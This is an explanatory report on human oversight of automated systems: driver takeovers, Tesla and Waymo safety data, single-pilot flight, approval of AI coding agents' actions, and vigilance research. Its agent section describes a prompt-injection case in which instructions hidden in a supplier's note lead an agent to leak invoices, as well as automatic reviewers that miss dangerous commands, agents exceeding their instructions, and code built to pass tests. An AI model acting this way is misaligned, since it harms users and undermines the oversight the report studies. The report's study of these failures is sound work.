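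Martens and Zhang add that their meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A driver can grab the wheel within a second of an alert and swerve into a car they haven't seen, and a sensor in the steering wheel would still record a fast takeover. A driver with ten seconds to spare may sensibly use several of them to check the mirrors, which is one reason urgent takeovers are faster. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so.

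### Driver assistance that needs constant watching

Level 2 systems, also called partial automation, put a human on the loop, meaning the car keeps driving unless the person intervenes. American insurers have found little sign that these systems make driving safer. IIHS (2024) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for several years. IIHS's president, David Harkey, described partial automation as a convenience like power windows or heated seats, not a safety technology.

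The clear benefit came from simpler equipment that brakes in an emergency and otherwise leaves the driving to the person. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Adding cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, or Nissan's partial automation, brought no further reduction. Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer* reports that such claims were 13% lower for BMWs with emergency braking and 25% lower for those that also had distance-keeping cruise control. A package that added lane-centring left the 25% figure almost unchanged.

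Crash records were more favorable to these systems than insurance claims were. Edmunds reports 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes for Rogues with warnings and emergency braking, 54% fewer for those that also had the cruise control, and even fewer for cars with partial automation. IIHS nevertheless concluded that partial automation itself added no safety benefit. People who pay for the more expensive package may drive differently, or on different roads, so their lower crash rate doesn't show that the package prevented crashes.

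These studies would probably miss a modest benefit, because they compare cars that have partial automation with cars that don't, regardless of whether drivers use it. If drivers used it for a tenth of their miles and it halved the crash rate on those miles, total crashes would fall by only 5%. The vehicles were also 5 to 11 years old, according to F&I and Showroom's *Partial automation doesn’t add to safety*, and IIHS accepted that newer systems might do better. The findings are good evidence against claims that the early systems greatly improved safety, but much weaker evidence about the systems on sale now.

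### What regulators found at Tesla

The best evidence on a more capable system comes from investigations of Tesla by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot, its older system. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, 2024) records that Tesla concluded Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances. NHTSA agreed that the controls and warnings were sometimes too weak for a system that needs constant supervision. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another to check whether the recall had fixed the problem.

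Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. FSD relies entirely on cameras. Its software is supposed to detect when their view is impaired and warn the driver, but in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed it gave no warning or did so only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

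Such a failure removes the alert that most takeover experiments depend on. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA told Tesla that the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening. A driver facing the same glare can sometimes guess that the cameras are not working well. But a person can often see a lorry clearly through haze that a camera cannot see through, and then has no sign from the road that the car is about to hit it.

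NHTSA is also examining whether FSD breaks traffic law. Carrier Management (2025) reported that this investigation covered 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes. Some of the cars had driven through red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, citing partly redacted federal records.

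None of this gives a crash rate. The visibility investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles, and whether nine crashes is many or few depends on how far those vehicles drove with FSD switched on. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. It also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The records contain only the errors that drivers failed to correct. A driver who braked in time for the same lorry would have had no crash to report, so the share of errors that drivers catch is unknown.

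In its letter, NHTSA counts FSD as "engaged" in a crash if it was on at any point in the 15 seconds before the crash. At motorway speed, a car covers 450 metres in that time. The count therefore includes crashes in which the driver had already taken over, which is reasonable because a bad takeover is one way partial automation can fail.

### Safety drivers in test cars

Companies developing driverless cars first test them with a safety driver, who sits at the controls and intervenes when the software makes a mistake. The job resembles supervising a Level 2 car, except that the software is unfinished and the driver is paid to watch it.

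In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Constant human supervision was meant to guard against software errors, but it failed. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names this crash as one of two that damaged public confidence enough to shut down a driverless programme. In the other, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

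Better software doesn't necessarily make a car with a safety driver safer, because the driver may miss a larger share of the remaining errors. As an invented example, suppose the software makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and the driver misses 1% of them, causing one crash. If engineers cut the errors to 10, but the driver has grown used to a car that rarely makes errors and now misses 10% of them, there is still one crash. Laboratory research on vigilance gives good reason to expect some decline in drivers' ability to catch errors as errors become rarer.

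The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 89 crashes of Waymo's self-driving cars between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. The cars had no driver aboard in 64 of these crashes and a safety driver supervising in the other 25. Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so the crash rates with and without a safety driver can't be compared to see how much difference safety drivers make.

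### Cars that ask for advice

Driverless cars still have people to help them, usually by answering questions rather than steering. If a car's software can't find a way past a blocked lane, the car can stop and send a question to an employee in an office. The employee might confirm that the lane is closed or suggest another way round, and the software then does the driving. Teoh and colleagues distinguish this remote assistance from remote operation, in which a distant person works the controls directly.

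Someone who steers a car remotely has to go through every step of a takeover, with the added delay of a video link. A remote adviser who doesn't steer can take half a minute to understand the scene if the car is standing still. The adviser can therefore help with difficult decisions, but the car has to handle anything urgent by itself, such as a child running into the road, because the adviser can't react in time.

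The main weakness of having a few people help many cars is that cars may have to wait. The robots-per-person formula for field robots assumes that machines need help one after another, but cars in the same city can all need it at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question every four hours, and each answer takes a minute. That is 250 minutes of work an hour, which ten people can handle easily. If a power cut then put out the traffic lights and every car asked for help within a few minutes, the same ten people would need 100 minutes to clear the queue, and the last cars would stand in the road until then. Extra staff would shorten the wait, but it would probably be cheaper and more reliable to have the software treat dead traffic lights as an ordinary situation.

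Federal crash data contain little information about how companies use their remote staff. One category covers both remote assistance and remote operation. In the IIHS sample, that category contained only Cruise vehicles, and every crash with no operator recorded involved a Waymo vehicle. The IIHS researchers want the regulator to define the two roles and record them separately.

### Waymo's crash record

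Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers.

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
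| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The method comes from papers by Waymo's own researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. They calculate the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and the miles people drove in the areas where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of those are never reported to the police. They make no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag or cause serious injury.

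Each of these choices affects the result, so it is useful that Teoh and colleagues at IIHS built their benchmark differently. They read the account of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the 736 crashes. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers on the same types of road, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75% below. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

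The two benchmarks agree on the direction but can be far apart in size.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Phoenix | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | 1.95 | 6.71 |
| Human drivers, IIHS | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Waymo cars, Waymo's count | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Waymo cars, IIHS's count | 0.25 | 0.31 |

In Phoenix, correcting for unreported crashes explains almost the whole gap between the human rates. If police hear of only 68% of injury crashes, 1.33 becomes 1.96. In San Francisco, the same correction gives about 1.87, far below 6.71. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from location. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the crowded streets where its cars do most of their driving. Waymo's choice seems fairer, but it depends more on modelling. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco would still be 64% below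 the lower human figure of 1.87.

Some of the Waymo cars' advantage comes from having fewer people in them to injure, rather than from how well they drive. The car was empty in nearly half of the 64 driverless crashes that IIHS counted. IIHS treats this as a statistical bias, but putting fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, unless robotaxis add traffic to the roads.

Vehicle age also affects the comparison, because the benchmark covers all drivers, including those in old cars without emergency braking. IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, at 0.04 against 0.43 times per million miles. If emergency braking prevented 49% of such crashes, as with the Nissan Rogues, a fleet of human-driven cars that all had it would have a rate of at least 0.22, since some cars in the benchmark already have it. Waymo's rate would still be at least 80%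 lower, though it is based on only two crashes. Waymo also cites a comparison, made with the insurer Swiss Re, of its insurance claims with those of the newest human-driven cars.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. A city can use it to judge whether its streets are safer with Waymo's cars than with the present mix of drivers, but it doesn't show whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. IIHS cautions that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a service safe. In 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

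### Why companies are hard to compare

American rules require companies to report crashes involving automated driving but not the miles driven. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only large robotaxi operator that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

The crash counts also need a lot of cleaning. IIHS began with 1,692 records, which described 977 incidents because companies filed updates and contractors filed duplicates. About a quarter of those incidents were not crashes, had not happened on a public road, or involved a car that a person was driving. In one of them, a car had scraped its underside while entering a car park. In June 2025 the regulator raised the reporting threshold for damage, so a company's count could fall without any change in how its cars drive.

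Comparing Tesla's supervised system, FSD, with Waymo would be even harder. FSD can drive on freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes and where crashes per mile follow a different pattern. A human driver also corrects some of FSD's errors, so its crash record reflects the driver and the system together, while Waymo's reflects the system alone. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA citing a Reuters investigation, which found that Tesla had based its claims that FSD is far safer than human driving on weak and misleading analysis.

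On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over the driving. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had certified the cars as meeting federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

### Why a limited area can be safer

Level 4 cars, which have nobody at the wheel, have a good safety record, while Level 2 cars with an attentive owner have shown little benefit. This is partly because a Level 4 company chooses where and when its cars drive, while a Level 2 car goes wherever its owner takes it.

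Suppose software makes one dangerous error per million miles on city streets where engineers have tested it thoroughly, and 100 per million miles elsewhere. A car that never leaves those streets makes one error per million miles. A car that drives one mile in twenty elsewhere makes about six. The second car would be as safe as the first only if its driver caught 83% of the errors. At 13,000 miles a year, that driver would face one error about every 13 years, and would have to recognise it within seconds.

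A company that can't rely on a driver to take over must also build a car that can handle its own failures, usually by slowing down and stopping. With partial automation, the designer can leave the hardest situations to the driver. These situations arise with little warning, as in the glare crashes, and the driver may have done nothing but watch for the past hour.

The advantage lasts only while the limits on where and how the machine operates match what it can handle. Teoh and colleagues warn that Waymo's results may not hold in new places or for other companies. Similarly, a Felixer tested in the desert later fired at koalas elsewhere. In Austin, the newest city in their study, Waymo's crash rate was about the same as that of human drivers, although the sample was small. By June 2026, Waymo's own count showed 84% fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark.

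### One pilot at the controls

An airliner can't pull over, so a person or a machine must keep flying it after any failure. European rules require two pilots on all jet airliners. Manufacturers have proposed letting one of them fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Long flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest, and the proposal would reduce the number needed.

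EASA required the arrangement to be at least as safe as having two pilots at the controls. In a study for the agency, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate this. They drew on earlier research, interviews, a survey and two sets of simulator experiments.

Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. In the experiments, resting pilots were supposed to wait 15 minutes before touching the controls or joining in decisions, but most participants found the rule hard to follow. Several said a fixed waiting time was unrealistic in an emergency, especially for a captain. So pilots, like drivers, can reach the controls before they understand the situation.

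In a more favourable result, crews who had to cut a rest period short performed no worse when an engine then caught fire. But the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

The lone pilot may also fall ill. In a simulation study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. Cameras and heart-rate sensors are not yet as reliable as a colleague, particularly when a pilot is confused but still awake. Software could look for illogical commands, but during cruising flight a pilot may not need to give a command for a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot regularly, but they would probably notice a problem later than someone in the next seat.

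The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. During one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks in place of the second pilot, but Rutten and colleagues found no solution that covers them all. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the proposed solo periods last 120 to 150 minutes and healthy pilots go on average a little more than every two hours.

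The manufacturers had not disclosed details of their planned systems, so the study couldn't test whether these would close the gaps. It is evidence that the case for one pilot is unproven, but it doesn't show that the case could never be made. The financial case is also uncertain, because Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for new equipment and training and to save nothing unless regulators also relaxed the limits on working hours.

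By January 2025, EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations by three years, to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It later suspended the work, which pilots' unions had opposed (Airport Technology, *EASA suspends single pilot operations*). EASA first wants better ways to monitor pilots' health and manage their workload, and more automated safety functions.

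## Approving the actions of software agents

A software agent can stop at any step and wait for a person, whereas an airliner has to keep flying while its pilot thinks. An AI coding agent, for example, is a language model that works on a program by itself, using tools to read files, edit them and run commands. Its makers can put a human check almost anywhere in this process, but it is hard to choose checks that people will carry out properly.

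### From a request to a finished change

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent searches the code, reads the payment files and perhaps writes a plan. It edits a few files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Once the tests pass, it submits a pull request, a proposed change that other developers can review before it becomes part of the shop's software.

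A developer can approve an agent's plan, approve each command before it runs, interrupt the agent while it works, or review the pull request at the end. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a commercial agent, Devin, that asks for approval of both the plan and the pull request. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents instead ran from start to finish and left users to inspect the result.

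Reviewing only an agent's code can miss harm done by the commands it runs. An agent could delete customer records while testing the payment fix and still submit a correct fix. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, including reading passwords and running destructive commands. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. Careful code reviewers were therefore only slightly more careful about approving actions.

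### How supervision changes with experience

The largest set of usage data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

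The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action ("in the loop") to watching and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). The figures fit this explanation, but they don't show how closely people watch. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Nobody knows how many of the 91% of turns these users didn't interrupt included an action they should have stopped.

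### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone does not show how well users catch dangerous requests. If 30 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject those 30, and a reviewer who rejected 30 at random would catch about one of them, but both would approve 97%. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

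Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they read the plans. But a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure can't measure how often users catch flawed plans.

To measure how often people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a second AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

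Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through. Requiring both a person and the check to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have brought back every approval prompt.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at risk than real users, who may do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It found a difference in the same direction among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose which arrangement to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

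### When the prompt leaves out the danger

Even an attentive person can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt shows only the last step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check some invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called "report". The agent then asks for permission to send "report" to the auditor, and the request looks harmless.

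Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
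| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance.

Fuller prompts made people refuse more safe requests as well as more unsafe ones. By the break-even formula, reviewers would reduce the number of wrong decisions only if more than about 16% of requests were unsafe, whether they saw the short description or the best prompt. The share of unsafe requests in ordinary work is probably far lower, so the best prompt is worth its extra time only where an unsafe action does much more harm than a needless refusal. Leaking a client's invoices probably does that much harm, but misnaming a file does not.

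### When review becomes the limit

An organisation can also rely on people to review the finished code, but agents may produce more than reviewers can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

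He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened at the same time for all developers, so the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused.

The steady revert share is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But it reflects only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. It leaves out faults that developers repair with new code, faults nobody has found yet, and code that works but is hard to maintain. A constant share of a larger output also means more reverts in total, and He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold.

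Meanwhile the company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold and its pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Given these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, so most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of pull requests that were reverted stayed flat, perhaps because the lost human reviews had prevented few reverts, or because automated reviewers caught the same faults. The records can't distinguish these explanations because the company changed human and automated review at the same time.

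Reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, comments per line on changes made with AI had fallen to 36% of the rate in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. The rate for other changes had fallen to 46%, so the volume of AI code may be drawing reviewers' attention away from human code too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

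AI reviewers help with some of this work, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that they remove the problem of volume. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go without human review. Otherwise, reviewers who are short of time will decide.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents impede the human oversight they depend on. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging the safety of each step. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and people get used to approving its repeated requests without looking. Over time, people who leave the work to an agent lose some of the skill they need to judge it.

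They add that users' approvals could also affect how later agents behave. Developers often train models on human reactions, so if tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more such summaries. Later models would then be even harder to supervise well.

Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about repeated requests, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The feedback loop is a hypothesis without direct evidence. One objection is that people will adapt, and the rise in interruptions among experienced users is a small sign that some do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

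The proposed remedies keep human approval but have people make fewer and better decisions. An agent would act without approval within fixed limits and submit related actions as one batch. Employers would plant known errors to check whether supervisors are still paying attention, and would give supervisors who miss too many a break or other work. They would also stop rewarding supervisors for how much output they approve.

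### Restricting the agent instead of asking the person

Others would rely much less on a person's attention. Constant prompts can reduce protection, because people switch them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

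A sandbox is a restricted area of a computer that limits which files an agent can change and whether it can reach the internet. Trębacz and colleagues describe how OpenAI combines a sandbox with an automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 typical actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, so neither the reviewer nor a person had to approve them. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in three.

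Making actions reversible also reduces the need for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can edit files inside a project without a check because developers can restore the old copies from version control. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more general rule, which sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo it. A system that follows the rule always blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the harmless ones and requires a person's approval for the rest.

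Automatic tests can check every change without getting tired, but only for what their authors thought to test. If the tests for the payment fix cover only credit cards, the agent's code can pass them and still charge customers twice when they pay with gift vouchers. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that when an agent can run the tests while it works, a pass doesn't mean that it built what the user asked for. Yet developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) tended to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

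Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of these cases it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that such a check is better than constant prompts, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August study, and he wants more independent tests. He prefers to deny agents access to harmful tools and to private data, such as passwords, that they could leak.

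### Comparing the designs

The most direct comparison of approval designs, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), used everyday tasks rather than programming. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond the user's request.

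| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model allows routine actions, person decides the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets standing rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Standing rules did worst because people chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Rules set to "never" blocked every unrequested action they covered. This is evidence against relying on ordinary users to write their own limits, but not against limits that a manufacturer or employer sets.

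In the second arrangement, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the person, who approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions the task required. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because a user might want travel insurance they didn't ask for.

Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic block, which traced where each file came from and stopped actions that broke the user's limits or that it could not fully trace. For one agent, it cut the share of attacks that caused harm from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little loss of legitimate work. Volunteers shown the best prompt approved 24% of unsafe requests, though the two tests used different cases.

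None of these studies compares a sandbox, an automatic check and human approval on the same real work over several months. The evidence so far favours using limits and automatic checks for routine actions and reserving human approval for the few with serious consequences. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, although its own model classified them. At that rate, a person who approved only irreversible actions would see 50 prompts in about 6,250 actions, rather than in 50 actions.

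## How supervisors' attention and judgement weaken

In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Psychologists have studied three effects that could produce such a decline. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare signals the longer one keeps watch. Complacency means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

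The three often occur together, but a remedy for one may not work for another. A rest may help someone who has watched a screen for too long, but probably won't help someone who trusts the machine over a gauge.

### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that revealed German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

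Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like hand that moved in regular single steps and to report the occasional double step. According to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

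Psychologists still disagree about why watchers miss more signals over time. Watchers may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or look away or daydream. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of 75 years of research, traces the dispute to 1963, when one pair of researchers found growing reluctance and another pair found a loss of ability. These two explanations are hard to tell apart because watchers seldom raise false alarms. Growing reluctance should reduce both false alarms and detections, but when there are hardly any false alarms to begin with, only detections can fall noticeably, which looks like a loss of ability.

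This dispute matters for supervision because the two kinds of decline affect false overrides differently. Suppose a supervisor at first catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 10% of correct outputs. In the standard statistical model of detection, a supervisor who becomes more reluctant to object, but no less able, might catch 53% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs. A supervisor who becomes less able might also catch 53% of errors but still wrongly override 10% of correct outputs.

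| Per 1,000 outputs | Machine's errors missed | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh supervisor | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| More reluctant | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| Less able | 24 | 95 | 119 |

The reluctant supervisor leaves fewer errors in total than the fresh one but lets through more than twice as many of the machine's errors. This is an improvement if all errors are equally harmful, but it is much worse if the machine's errors are the dangerous ones.

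Some of the reluctance may be reasonable. *The vigilance decrement* describes the psychologist Angus Craig's analysis of 30 studies, which supports the idea that people first overestimate how common signals are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate.

### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss rare targets when they can look for as long as they like. In visual search experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, each picture stayed on the screen until the person decided whether it contained a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in these experiments missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

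People who rarely find anything search less thoroughly. They look at fewer objects in each picture and answer "absent" sooner, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Some misses may also come from pressing the "absent" button out of habit. Training doesn't remove the problem, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and American airport screeners. Radiologists' targets can be even rarer than Wolfe's. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

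As a machine improves, its errors become rarer, so its supervisor may miss a larger share of them. The table shows what would happen if supervisors missed machine errors at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers missed targets.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Machine wrong 50% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 500 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 465 | 7 |
| Errors missed | 35 | 3 |
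| Outputs checked per error caught | 2 | 143 |

The better machine is still much safer, because its errors became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose only about fourfold. The invented example of the safety driver, in which better software did not reduce crashes, assumed a much steeper rise in misses. But a person supervising the better machine catches far fewer errors for the same work.

These figures come from volunteers looking for simple targets, and many machines make errors much less often than once in 100 outputs. Wolfe's results don't show what the catch rate would be at one error in 10,000.

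### Complacency and the steady machine

People may also check a machine less because its performance has been steady. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice the ones it missed.

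For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one. Some of the constant routines had the low detection rate, so a supervisor may become complacent about a machine that performs consistently, even if it performs poorly.

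When watching the routine was their only task, people were very good at noticing its failures, however reliable it was. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. A person with three tasks may sensibly give the least attention to the one a machine appears to be handling well. A farmer who orders supplies from a parked vehicle while robots work nearby is in a similar position.

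Mackworth's watchers also had only one task and still got worse, but their signal was a brief movement that they could miss by blinking. A supervisor's job may resemble either experiment. Anyone who looks can easily notice a steady red light on a failed machine, while noticing that a car is drifting slightly towards the kerb requires continuous watching.

### Automation bias

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator in which they followed a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map, and pressed a button if a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

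The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and recommended the wrong response to another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid followed its wrong recommendations 65% of the time, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, adds that nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

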